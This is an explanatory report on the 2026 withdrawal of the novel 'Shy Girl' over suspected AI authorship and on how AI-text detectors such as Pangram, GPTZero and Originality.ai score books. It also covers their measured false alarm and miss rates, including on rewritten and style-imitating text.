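# Can Publishers Detect AI-Written Books? The Evidence After Shy Girl

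## What happened to Shy Girl, and what did publishers and agents then admit?

An AI-text detector is software that estimates, from the wording alone, whether a language model such as ChatGPT wrote a passage. Publishers had to take a public position on detectors in March 2026, when Hachette, one of the largest trade publishers in the world, withdrew *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by the American writer Mia Ballard. Readers had suspected for months that a model wrote much of it, and three detectors gave the same result. By the end of the month, publishers and literary agents were conceding that the detectors on sale are unreliable and that a writer can get past them by rewriting. If they are right, publishers cannot reliably check an author's claim to have written a book.

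### How a book reaches a publisher

A novelist who wants a large publisher normally starts with a literary agent, who sells manuscripts to publishers for a share of the author's earnings. The author sends a query letter, about a page describing the book and its writer, often with the opening chapters attached. Agents turn down most queries. An agent who likes the sample asks for the whole manuscript, may ask for revisions, and then offers the book to editors. An editor who wants it has to persuade colleagues in sales and publicity before making an offer. In the contract, the author promises that the work is original. Months of editing follow, first on the story and structure and then on the sentences, before a copy-editor corrects grammar and consistency and the book goes to proofs. The publisher sends advance copies to reviewers and other novelists, whose praise appears on the cover.

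Countercraft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*, a newsletter piece by a working novelist, describes agents as the first filter and the layers of vetting and editing as traditional publishing's main offering. But agents and editors read to judge whether a book is good and whether it will sell. They have mostly relied on the author's promise about where the words came from.

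Self-publishing authors skip the whole sequence. They upload a finished text to a service such as Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing and put it on sale. If it does well, a publisher may buy the rights and publish its own edition. SHuSH's *Shy Girl is a window to the future*, from the newsletter of the Canadian publisher Sutherland House, says the big houses increasingly search self-published books for anything with sales momentum, relying on Amazon rankings and TikTok popularity instead of an editor's conviction. As Countercraft explains, the publisher wants to take over the sales quickly, before the book runs out of customers, and a US house that buys an already published book rarely edits it much. The text therefore arrives more or less finished. It may never have gone through an agent, and the editor has not seen the successive drafts that would ordinarily give the house some feel for how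 the author writes.

### From self-published hit to Hachette

Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, her second novel, in February 2025. Its heroine, Gia, is broke and lonely and agrees to live as a rich man's pet if he pays off her debts, but he then holds her captive. The book found an audience on TikTok, and according to The Washington Times (2026), it drew good early reviews and thousands of reader ratings on Goodreads.

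Hachette's British arm signed *Shy Girl* within months. The fullest account of what came next is *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year* (McIlroy, 2026), by Thad McIlroy, a publishing consultant who specialises in AI and later took the story to the press. He reports that Hachette made the UK deal directly with Ballard, without an agent. In June 2025 the commissioning editor, Areen Ali, told the trade magazine *The Bookseller* what a pleasure it had been to work with Ballard on "refining her brilliant novel".

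Press reports disagree about which Hachette imprint (a brand name under which a publisher sells books) was publishing the book, largely because there were two editions. The British edition came from Wildfire, and Hachette UK's *Shy Girl* page gives its sale date as 6 November 2025. The American edition belonged to Orbit. In Hachette Book Group's *Acquisition Announcement*, which McIlroy dates to 30 July 2025, Orbit said it had bought the North American rights from Wildfire and would publish the book in April 2026 on its Run For It list, with new chapters and an extra short story. Reports that name Orbit and catalogues that name Run For It therefore refer to the same edition.

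Sources disagree on the American release date. Hachette Book Group's pages for *Shy Girl* listed 7 April 2026 for the ebook and 21 April for the paperback. Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026) gives 19 May, and The Washington Times also gives May. A postponement of a few weeks would explain the difference. Hachette withdrew the American edition before any of these dates.

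### Readers' suspicions

Readers raised the question of AI well before any newspaper did, but sources disagree on how long before. Wall, in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, dates the start to mid-2025, when a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor posted a list of faults in the prose. Landymore, in *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI*, describes what sounds like the same post but dates it to January 2026. McIlroy places the first accusations earlier than either, five or six months before Orbit's announcement, which would mean within weeks of self-publication. McIlroy's date deserves the most weight because it rests on a Reddit thread that was already a year old when McIlroy read it in February 2026. It is also the most awkward date for Hachette, because anyone at the company who had searched for the title before signing could have found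 the accusation.

Readers complained about the book's style. Wall lists their objections: an adjective before almost every noun, a simile for almost every action, descriptions in threes, and a handful of words that keep recurring. In the opening paragraph, which SHuSH reprints, the narrator's stiff tulle dress, for example, brushes her "like a thousand tiny teeth" and in the same sentence becomes "a cruel lover". Schaub's *Publisher Pulls Book Following AI Allegations* quotes a Reddit commenter who claimed to have read hundreds of thousands of words of ChatGPT fiction and to recognise every tic. The commenter conceded that Ballard might have picked up a chatbot's style without using one, but thought that less likely.

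In January 2026 a YouTube channel called frankie's shelf posted a review, two hours and forty minutes long, that went through the novel line by line and argued that it was AI-written. More than a million people had watched it before the national press took notice. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly's 27 January review, *Shy Girl* (2026), called the book lackluster and short on depth but did not mention AI.

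### The 78% score

McIlroy heard about the book at the start of February 2026 from an account executive at Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector and so had a commercial interest in the story. The self-published version was no longer on sale, and British and German shops refused the order, so McIlroy asked a friend in Austria to find a copy of the Hachette ebook without copy protection. The friend emailed one the next day. McIlroy converted the file, removed the bonus section and bonus story, and sent the rest to Pangram, which reported overnight that 78.4% of the document was AI-generated. Two other detectors, Originality and GPTZero, supported the finding.

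The 78.4% figure is the proportion of the book's text that the detector flagged, not the probability that a model wrote the book. It applies to the British edition. McIlroy later borrowed the self-published version through an interlibrary loan and compared the two. Hachette had copy-edited the novel and added a section called "Before: Beverly's Story", so at least one person at the publisher had gone through it line by line, apparently without questioning where the text came from. The comparison fits fairly well with Countercraft's earlier guess that Hachette did little more than copy-edit the book and check for typos.

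McIlroy offered the story to *The New York Times*, which ruled out using a consultant as the reporter and gave it to Alexandra Alter, who covers publishing. She and McIlroy exchanged emails and calls for about five weeks from 6 February. The *Times* quoted McIlroy briefly as an expert in its published articles but did not mention where the story had come from, and this omission became a separate grievance. It also hid how the scores came about, which matters to anyone weighing the evidence. SHuSH observes that a reader of the *Times* would suppose the newspaper and Pangram had thought of testing the novel themselves.

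### The withdrawal

The *Times* presented its evidence to Hachette on Wednesday 18 March 2026. The next day, Hachette said that Orbit would not publish the American edition and that the British edition would be discontinued. By that afternoon the novel was gone from Amazon and from Hachette's website. The British edition had sold about 1,800 print copies, according to the sales tracker NielsenIQ BookData.

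Hachette maintains that the *Times*'s inquiry did not prompt the cancellation. It told the *Times* that the decision followed a thorough and lengthy review of the text, and told *The Wall Street Journal* that its American and British imprints had both been investigating for some weeks. It also said that Orbit had decided to cancel before the article appeared (Somers, 2026, *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*). SHuSH suspects that the decision was made in the single day between the newspaper's approach and its article, which would fit Hachette's statement about Orbit but not its claim of a weeks-long investigation. McIlroy guesses that the *Times* may have held the story back to give Hachette time to prepare a response, which could reconcile the two versions.

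Hachette also did not explain how it had examined the book. Countercraft says it is unclear how anyone at the company determined that AI was involved, and Wall notes that Hachette made no definitive statement on the accusation. Hachette did say that it requires submissions to be original and asks authors to disclose any use of AI. A publisher could cancel a novel on that basis without concluding that a model wrote it, since doubt about whether the author had kept to the terms would be enough. Wall suggests copyright as another motive, because American law protects only work with a human author, and a publisher that is unsure who wrote a book can't be sure what rights it holds.

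### Ballard's account

Ballard denies using AI to write the novel. In an email to the *Times*, she said an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used AI, and The Washington Times adds that this happened without her knowledge. She said she could not discuss how the editing was done because she was taking legal action. She wrote that the controversy had ruined her name "for something I didn't even personally do". She has since taken down her social media accounts. Countercraft points to an earlier YouTube comment, apparently by Ballard, saying that a friend had edited the book and changed a lot of the wording, and that she had not had time for a final pass to check the changes.

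Ballard's denial is consistent with the detectors' scores, because she accepts that AI went into the text but disputes who put it there. A detector analyzes only the words, so it would flag them whether the author had generated a chapter or an editor had run the author's chapter through a chatbot. Even the self-published edition would not settle the matter, because Ballard says the editor had already worked on it. A draft from before the edit would help, but McIlroy had only the two published versions.

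Some of those who think the book is largely AI text still think Hachette treated Ballard badly. McIlroy objects that the publisher cancelled her without giving her a chance to defend herself, when it could have published with a clear notice and let readers judge. SHuSH argues that Hachette may be more to blame than Ballard, because it bought a book from a market known to be full of AI text, months after readers began accusing it, and showed no visible interest in either fact. Countercraft is less forgiving of the author because it holds writers responsible for the edits they accept. That seems right as a rule about contracts and finished books, but it doesn't establish whether Ballard knew about any AI text.

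### What the trade conceded

In late March 2026, *The Guardian* reported that publishers and agents considered AI-text detectors unreliable and easy to evade by rewriting. It also reported that the literary agent Kate Nash had received a query letter that still contained the AI prompt.

A prompt, the instruction a user types into a chatbot, can end up in a letter to an agent when the sender copies it along with the reply and does not reread the result. It is far stronger evidence than a detector's score, which is inferred from style, so the accused can always answer that people write like that too. It is hard to think of an innocent way for a prompt to get into such a letter. However, it shows only that the sender asked a model for help with the letter, not how much of the wording the sender then changed.

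Looking for leftover prompts in query letters is also a very poor method of screening. An author can remove a prompt by deleting a line or two, so the method catches only careless authors, and an agent learns nothing from a letter without a prompt. Above all, a prompt is evidence about the letter, not the manuscript. Countercraft reports that agents are seeing obviously AI-written query letters for books that do not look AI-written, at least at a glance. This happens because many novelists who would never use a chatbot for their fiction regard the query letter as a sales chore. According to Countercraft, agents are turning these authors down anyway because they doubt they can trust someone who would use AI for the letter. That may be a sensible way to choose clients, but rejecting them does not show how their novels were written.

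People in publishing tend to combine three claims into one complaint about detectors. Each claim needs its own evidence, since any one of them could be true while the others are false.

One kind of error is a false positive, in which a detector flags text that a person wrote. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags. Suppose a publisher runs 1,000 novels from the 1990s through a detector, and it flags ten of them. No language model of that decade could have written a novel, so all ten flags are mistakes, and the false positive rate is 1%. These mistakes harm the author, and can end a career because publishing depends on reputation.

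The second claim is that detectors miss AI text. A false negative is an AI-written text that a detector labels as human, and the false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it mislabels this way. If the same publisher had a model generate 200 novels and the detector passed 30 of them, the rate would be 15%. These errors harm the publisher and its readers. The false positive rate is measured on human-written books and the false negative rate on AI-written ones, so a detector can do well on one measure and terribly on the other. For example, a program that never flagged anything would have a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100%. Most detectors produce a score and flag any text above some cut-off, so raising the cut-off usually reduces false accusations but increases misses. When someone calls a detector "unreliable", a publisher needs to know which error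 they mean.

The third claim is that rewriting defeats detectors. A writer takes text that a detector would flag and changes the wording, by hand or with software, until the detector no longer flags it. This is a false negative, but a false-negative rate measured on unedited chatbot output doesn't show how often this happens. A detector might catch nearly everything that comes straight from a model but very little of what someone has made a determined effort to rewrite. This claim could matter most to publishers, since the authors most anxious to hide their use of AI are also the most likely to rewrite its output.

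*Shy Girl* does not clearly illustrate any of the three. Three detectors flagged the book, so they did not miss it, and any attempt to disguise the text failed. It is not a clear false positive either, because Ballard says that her editor used AI. It is debatable how much of the 78.4% the editor's changes could account for, and whether a flag is a mistake when a person wrote a passage and a model then reworded it. Simple definitions of error assume that each text is either human or AI, but on Ballard's account her novel is both. Even when a flag is correct, the publisher may learn that AI text is present and still not know whether the author deceived anyone.

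McIlroy, who relied on detectors to make the case, partly agrees with the sceptics. McIlroy thinks the belief that these programs are seriously flawed took hold two or three years earlier, and that they have improved a great deal since. Even so, McIlroy would use their reports only as guidance, presume innocence, and run any text through at least three services, knowing that all three could be wrong. That last caution is sound because different detectors may react to the same habits of style. An author who happens to write that way would then set off all of them, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears.

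### Asking authors instead

Few people in publishing would discuss this on the record. About a week after the withdrawal, Publishers Weekly asked the five biggest American publishers how they were adapting, and only Penguin Random House replied. It said it consults authors about their use of generative AI. Its contracts call for "original" work, which is ambiguous when applied to AI use, so it had also trained its editorial staff to agree on limits with authors and illustrators in person.

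Agents were more forthcoming, though the two the magazine quoted spoke about openness and didn't discuss detection software. Jennifer Weltz, president of the Jean V. Naggar Literary Agency, blamed the affair on a failure of communication and transparency and expected more mistakes before the industry found a better approach. Hannah Bowman of Liza Dawson Associates, who chairs the AI committee of the American agents' association, wanted everyone involved in making a book, including publishers, to be clear about how they use AI tools. Both agents propose asking authors about their use of AI, and neither statement is evidence of how well detectors work.

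Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, came closest to the first of the three claims. She told the magazine that accusations of AI use are "incredibly difficult to prove" and will inevitably fall on some authors who never used it. She asked how those authors would prove that their writing was human. She also doubted Hachette's motives. She saw limits on authors' use of AI as more a market position than an ethical principle, and noted that the company became concerned only after readers pushed back. In its guidance to authors, Hachette allows itself to use AI for what it calls operational tasks, including short marketing copy, but admits that operational and creative work can be hard to separate.

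McIlroy warns that after *Shy Girl*, an author who admits to using AI for even one sentence risks losing the contract, so it is safer to say nothing. Publishers who cannot rely on honest disclosure will then turn to detectors, whatever they think of them. Countercraft instead advises authors to disclose anything beyond spellchecking and research as the safer course, and points out that publishers have knowingly published books that used AI openly. But AI was part of those books' appeal, and a novelist who used it to polish a few chapters of an ordinary thriller has much less reason to expect publishers to accept it.

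Events have so far largely matched McIlroy's prediction. By November 2026, Penguin Random House was saying openly that it uses AI detection, according to *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026). That same month, the literary scout Kelly Farber called on agents to agree on a common approach in *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection* (Farber, 2026). *Why the AI Detection Scandals Will End* (Friedman, 2026) expects the public scandals to die away soon, because those of 2026 involved books that publishers had bought before tools such as Pangram were widely used. That could well happen even if the detectors are poor. A journalist who runs a new novel through the same software as its publisher will usually get the same result, and so will probably miss any AI text that the publisher missed.

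## How does an AI-text detector arrive at a score for a whole book?

A detector cuts a novel into short passages, scores each one, and combines the results into a percentage. Developers have used two main methods to score a passage. The older method measures how predictable the wording is. The newer one trains a program on texts known to be written by people or by AI, and by 2026 all three detectors that flagged *Shy Girl* worked this way.

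### Measuring how predictable the words are

A language model writes by calculating how probable each possible next word is and then picking one, usually from among the likelier candidates. Its output therefore tends to consist of words that a similar model would also rate as probable. To test for this, a detector runs a language model over a finished text and records the probability of each word that actually appears. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

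perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n words. For example, if a sentence begins "She put the kettle" and the model gives each of the next three words, "on the stove", a probability of one half, the product is 1/8, its cube root is 1/2, and the perplexity is 2. If the sentence ends "on the piano" instead, and the model gives "piano" a probability of 1 in 2,000, the product drops to 1/8,000 and the perplexity rises to 20. Low perplexity means predictable wording, which counts towards a verdict of AI.

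Burstiness measures how much perplexity varies over a document. Suppose the four sentences in one paragraph have perplexities of 48, 52, 49 and 51, and those in another have 10, 60, 20 and 110. Both paragraphs average 50, so average perplexity can't distinguish them. But the standard deviation, which is roughly the distance of a typical sentence from the average, is under 2 in the first and about 39 in the second, so the first looks more like AI text. Tian explains in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* that GPTZero's first detector, released in January 2023, used burstiness because anyone can write one AI-like sentence by accident, but people vary their sentences and vocabulary over a document more than models do. According to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), that early version took its probabilities from GPT-2, an old, small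 OpenAI model, regardless of which model's text it was meant to detect.

Predictability is a poor guide to who wrote something. Plain or formulaic human prose is predictable too, and a writer can make AI text less predictable by swapping in rarer synonyms. Pangram, which sells a competing method, notes that perplexity detectors flag the Bible, the Declaration of Independence and *Frankenstein* as AI-written. These texts appear so often in training data that language models can predict almost every next word.

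GPTZero dropped the method in autumn 2023 and moved to deep learning, according to a notice on Tian's page and GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* So anyone who dismisses a 2026 score from GPTZero or Pangram because detectors flag the Declaration of Independence is criticising an older kind of program. However, an older version of *Is That Text AI or Not*, by Jonathan Gillham, the founder of Originality.ai, describes free detectors as relying on perplexity, burstiness or simple next-word prediction. Gillham is describing competitors, but an agent who pastes a chapter into an unfamiliar free tool should find out which method it uses.

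### Training a classifier

A classifier is a program that learns to sort things into categories from labelled examples, in this case texts marked human or AI. The program scores each text, and training adjusts its internal settings to bring the scores closer to the labels. Nobody writes a rule about similes or em dashes. Pangram compares the result to a map on which similar styles lie close together, with human and AI writing in different regions. A new passage's score depends on where it falls on the map, and no single habit of style decides the position. An accused author therefore has no list of reasons to answer. Gillham concedes that the patterns Originality.ai's detector picks up can't be turned into such a list.

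If a detector's human training examples were horror novels and its AI examples were recipes, it could get a perfect score just by telling horror from cookery. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram dealt with this problem by pairing human texts with "synthetic mirrors", AI texts on the same topic and of about the same length. For an essay, Pangram might ask a model to suggest a title and then write an essay of the same length under it. Sometimes the model was given the original's opening sentences to continue, which pushed it towards the human author's style and made the pair harder to tell apart.

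More examples alone did not solve the problem. Most pairs are easy, so after a while the program gains almost nothing from another random batch. With a million examples, Emi and Spero still could not get accuracy above 98%, which would mean one wrong verdict in every 50 texts. Their answer was hard-negative mining. A "negative" in this field is a text without the thing the detector looks for, in this case a human text, and a hard negative is one that the detector wrongly flags. The procedure runs as follows:

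1. Train a first version on a starting set of about 360,000 texts.
2. Run it over a pool of millions of human texts, all from 2021 or earlier. Since people wrote all of them, every flag is a mistake.
3. Take a random sample of the mistakes, up to 10,000 from each kind of writing, and have a language model write a mirror for each.
4. Add the mistakes and their mirrors to the training set and retrain.
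5. Repeat until the new version is no better than the last.

Step 3 pairs each wrongly flagged human text with a mirror, a close AI imitation, so that the program has to learn what distinguishes the two. If it received only the human texts, it could learn to pass anything that resembled them, including AI text. Emi and Spero report that the share of human-written books wrongly flagged fell from 0.85% to 0.01%, measured on books kept out of the mining.

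The procedure corrects mistakes only on the kinds of human writing in the pool, which stops in 2021. The pool therefore can't include the style of a novelist who has since picked up some of ChatGPT's habits from reading its output every day. Pangram acknowledges that it will have to adjust as the language changes.

The 2024 report describes an early version. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), which documents the version released in May 2026, describes a score from 0 to 1. A passage scoring 0.25 or less counts as human and one scoring 0.75 or more as AI, with two grades of AI assistance in between. Pangram 4 followed in July. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as better at finding where human and AI text meet.

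By late 2026, a publisher could also use a general-purpose model instead of a specialised detector. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave such models a single document and a prompt asking, among other things, how much of the prose AI had produced. The best models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, matched Pangram 4.1. They could also quote the phrases that pointed to AI and explain why, which would give an accused author something to respond to. But the documents averaged 751 words, so the result applies to passages rather than whole novels.

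### From passages to a book

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, set out a complete procedure for a book. They scanned more than 14,000 self-published novels with Pangram 3.3. They first removed the parts that aren't the story, such as the copyright page, acknowledgements and author biography, then split each book into chapters and sent the chapters to Pangram one at a time. Pangram cut each chapter into windows and returned a label, a score and a word count for every window, along with its position in the text. The researchers then counted the windows across the whole book:

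AI share = 100 × windows not labelled human ÷ all windows

Suppose a detector divides a 90,000-word novel into 300 windows of 300 words each. If it labels 66 windows human and flags the other 234, the AI share is 234 ÷ 300, or 78%. These numbers are illustrative and do not reconstruct the *Shy Girl* scan.

Chakrabarty and colleagues sorted books into three bands: no AI text at 0%, light AI text up to 25%, and substantial AI text above that. In the 300-window novel, one flagged window gives a share of 0.33%, which moves the book from the "no AI text" band to the light band. The 76th flagged window moves it to the substantial band.

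Pangram 4 labels text in finer detail. Utomo (2026), a developer at a company that sells an AI writing tool, explains in the guide *Pangram 4* that the detector works on overlapping windows of 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It classifies each token, averages the results where windows overlap, and smooths the labels into runs of about two sentences or more. The final percentages are shares of the document's characters, not of its windows. Under the Chakrabarty formula, a window of 100 words counts as much as one of 400, so the two methods could give somewhat different figures for a book even if they agreed about every passage.

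How the program divides the text can also change the result. Two days after releasing Pangram 3.3, the company replaced it with a version that used the same underlying model but divided documents of more than 450 words differently. Every novel is longer than that, so the same manuscript could have received a different percentage later that week. Utomo quotes a teacher who noticed the effect on a small scale when paragraphs that Pangram had marked as human turned red in another section, surrounded by different paragraphs. The research group Epoch AI also warns that companies can update their detectors without notice.

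A percentage therefore needs a date and the detector's version number. Even with both, an author may be unable to repeat the test if that version has been withdrawn. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports that Pangram planned to keep version 3 available only until 30 September 2026.

Cost also affects how much of a book gets scanned. At Pangram 4's standard price of five cents per 100 words, scanning the 90,000-word novel would cost $45. That is trivial for a publisher with one contract to sign, but it adds up for an agent with thousands of submissions. Chakrabarty and colleagues limited their own sample because full scans were expensive, and they mention earlier research that relied on 1,000-word previews. A preview of that length covers about three of the 300 windows, all from the opening, which an author is likely to have revised most,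 and leaves the later chapters unchecked.

### What 78% means

An AI share, such as the 78.4% reported for *Shy Girl*, is the portion of a book's text that the detector attributes to AI, not the chance that AI wrote the book. A book with a low share can still be almost certain to contain AI text. Suppose an author pasted in one chatbot-written chapter and wrote the other 29 herself. The share might be only 3%, but if all the flagged windows were together in that chapter, an editor would have good reason to ask about it. The chance that a flag is right depends on how often the detector makes mistakes and how common AI-written books are among those checked.

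Detectors have used percentages for both the likelihood that AI wrote a text and the share of the text that AI wrote, so the two are easy to confuse. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit of four detectors, describes a detector's score in the usual way, as a number that rises with the likelihood of AI. Originality.ai used to print that likelihood as a percentage. The older version of Gillham's page warned that "60% Original" meant the program was 60% confident that a person wrote the text, not that 60% of the text was human. The current version, for Originality.ai 5.0, says the score shows the percentage of AI involvement in the text. A publisher comparing an old report with a new one could easily miss that the meaning of "40% AI" has changed.

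Even the score for a single passage is not always a probability. Utomo gives Pangram 4's formula as the probability that the passage is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A passage that the program rates as certainly AI-assisted therefore scores 0.5, even though the program has no doubt about the label. Utomo quotes Pangram's documentation, which states that the score is "not the probability of the displayed discrete label".

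The Chakrabarty formula counts a flagged window in full, however much of it is AI text, so a score of 78% doesn't prove that a model wrote 78% of the words. If a model had written only half the words in each of the 234 flagged windows, it would have written 35,100 of the novel's 90,000 words, or 39%. The score can also be too low, since the 66 windows labelled human may contain AI sentences that the detector missed. The formula also gives a lightly polished window the same weight as one copied straight from a chatbot. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) explains that a score of 30% on a ten-page paper means that about three pages show patterns typical of a language model. Whether a model wrote those pages is an inference from the patterns.

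Pangram 4 also uses its percentages to label the whole document. The label is "AI" only if at least 80% of the characters fall in the AI-generated category, and "Human" only if at least 90% are human. Everything else is "Mixed". A novel that was 78% AI-generated by this measure would be labeled "Mixed", which sounds much less damaging than the wording a headline would use for the same figure.

### Why length helps, and where it stops helping

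A longer passage gives a steadier score. In the kettle example, one odd word raised the perplexity from 2 to 20 because there were only three words to average. Among 299 other words, each with a probability of one half, the same odd word would raise the perplexity only from 2 to about 2.05. Longer passages also help classifiers. Pangram sets a minimum word count because more words let it place a passage more precisely on its map.

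A book offers a further advantage because it has hundreds of windows. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector wrongly flags one human window in every 1,000, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that a human novel of 300 windows gets no flags is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74%, so roughly one human novel in four would have at least one flagged window. An editor who rejected every manuscript with a flag would turn away many honest authors. But under the same assumptions, the chance of ten or more false flags in one novel is about one in a trillion.

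But the windows of a novel share an author, a narrator and usually a genre, so whatever leads the detector to misread one window may well lead it to misread others. Utomo quotes an online commenter who makes the same point about checking ten works by one writer, where a single habit of style could get most of them flagged. Over a whole book, random error is very unlikely to produce a share of 78%. A share that high points to AI text or to a persistent misreading of the author's style, and a publisher can't find out which by scanning more chapters of the same book.

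An editor can learn more from where the flagged windows are than from how many there are. If a detector flags 30 of a book's 300 windows, the AI share is 10% wherever they fall. If the 30 form one continuous stretch, the editor can compare that chapter with the rest and ask how the author wrote it. If they are scattered through the book, the cause might be occasional AI edits or false alarms.

### Why a score cannot name the person responsible

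A detector analyzes only the words, so the scan of *Shy Girl* could not show whether Ballard or her editor had used AI, who had pasted the output into the manuscript, or whether Ballard knew.

Better detection of style doesn't show who used a chatbot. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could identify the company behind 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That might show that a chapter came from ChatGPT, but the author and her editor could both have had accounts. General-purpose models can also sometimes identify a human writer from style alone. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the writer of all 15 stories in the test by authors with more than a million Goodreads ratings. Success depends on how much of the writer's work was in the model's training data. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of none of the 91 stories by unknown authors, a group that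 would include most debut novelists. Even for a famous author, the method identifies the person whose style is on the page, who may not be the person who asked a chatbot to rewrite it.

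## How often are detectors wrong, and how far can a publisher trust a flag?

To measure how often detectors flag human writing, testers need texts that certainly came from people, so they usually use ones from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They can generate the AI text with a model. When several groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, the best commercial detectors almost never flagged the human writing and caught nearly all AI text that nobody had reworked. But some widely available tools flagged most of the human writing. Even when a detector rarely flags human writing, a large share of its flags can be wrong if very few of the books a publisher checks are AI-written.

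### False alarms on human writing

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews. They asked four language models of the time (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to write a counterpart to each passage, similar in subject and length. They then ran everything through Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and RoBERTa, a free open-source detector trained on the output of the old GPT-2 model. For each genre, they gave each detector the cut-off that best separated the human passages from the AI ones. The detectors then flagged the following shares of the human passages:

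| Genre | Average words | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% | 0.25% | 0.45% | 53% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0.13% | 0% | 69% |
| News | 460 | 0.08% | 0.26% | 1.0% | 78% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.75% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 31% |

The commercial detectors did worst on the shortest texts. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% in one genre and GPTZero's 3.3%, while Originality.ai returned no score for some passages. Publishers can mostly ignore those results because manuscripts are much longer. On the novel excerpts, all three commercial detectors had false positive rates below 0.5%. RoBERTa wrongly flagged more than half of the excerpts, about as many as random guessing would.

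The tools that an author or agent might find online differ just as widely. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, pasted ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier, into five such tools. Pangram reported 0% AI text in all ten. Originality.ai reported 0% in eight and 1% in two, and Grammarly reported 0% in eight and 7% and 9% in the others. ZeroGPT's figures ranged from 5% to 76%, including 66% for an obituary of Joan Didion. Sidekicker.ai did worst, scoring every article between 71% and 100%.

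Ten articles from one organisation are a small sample, and none was fiction. The Guild also included no AI text, so a program that called everything human would have made no mistakes. The test is still enough to rule out using Sidekicker.ai to judge anyone's work. The Guild says false alarms happen because models learned to write from polished human prose, so such prose resembles their output. That may be what misled ZeroGPT and Sidekicker.ai, but Pangram correctly judged the same ten articles to be human. A publisher who hears that "a detector" flagged a manuscript therefore learns very little without knowing which detector it was.

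Epoch AI tested writing closer to what a fiction editor reads. It gathered 495 passages of about 500 words each from 99 well-known writers, split equally among fiction, blogging and scientific writing. It checked each passage against a pre-2022 copy of the original and ran each detector at its default setting, as a publisher would. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages, a false positive rate of about 10% for fiction.

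This seems to conflict with the 0.25% that Jabarian and Imas found for Originality.ai on novels, but Epoch AI ran its test a year later, on a newer version of the program. Jabarian and Imas also took their novels from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old, out-of-copyright books, whereas Epoch AI used short fiction by published authors that is freely available online. Epoch AI's result is a better guide to how Originality.ai would have treated a modern novelist's work in mid-2026. It is also consistent with the program's good results on the Guild's articles, since Epoch AI found a false positive rate of only about 1% on blogs and scientific writing.

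Knowing how those 16 mistakes were spread among the writers would help a publisher that scans whole books. Each of the 33 fiction writers contributed five passages, so the mistakes came from at least four writers and at most 16. If four writers account for nearly all of them, Originality.ai consistently mistakes certain styles for AI writing, and it would flag most of a novel by one of those four. If 16 writers had one flagged passage each, their novels might each show an AI share of around 20%, which is high enough for a publisher to question the author but unlikely to make it cancel the contract.

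### Missed AI text

Commercial detectors rarely miss AI text that comes straight from a model. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 4,000 AI-written novel excerpts, 1,000 from each of four models, and Pangram missed none. Originality.ai missed at most 0.6% of any one model's excerpts. GPTZero caught every excerpt from GPT-4.1 and Gemini but missed 3.2% of those from Claude Opus 4. Short texts were harder to detect, and GPTZero missed 7% of the restaurant reviews written by Gemini.

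Epoch AI got similar results from newer models. It gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts of a few words, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog, and collected 297 passages. Pangram detected all of them, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

Few people who wanted to pass off a model's novel as their own would stop at a prompt like that. Epoch AI therefore also tried imitation. It showed each model five real passages by one of the 99 writers and asked for a new piece in the same style, which produced another 297 passages. The detectors missed far more of these, though much depended on the genre:

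| Share of imitations missed | Fiction | Blogs | Scientific writing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1% | 4% | 25% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 2% | 6% | 24% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 5% | 19% | 29% | 18% |

Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations but only one of the 99 fictional ones. Epoch AI does not explain the difference. Perhaps the conventions of a scientific paper leave both people and models less room for stylistic habits. Whatever the cause, publishers of popular science have more reason to worry about imitation than publishers of novels.

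Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed" as a miss, which makes the overall miss rates slightly higher. If a publisher treated "Mixed" as a reason to look more closely, Pangram's miss rate would fall from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. But the models had only five 500-word passages to imitate. A novelist with ten books could give a model hundreds of times as much of her own prose, and the test does not show how often detectors would miss the result.

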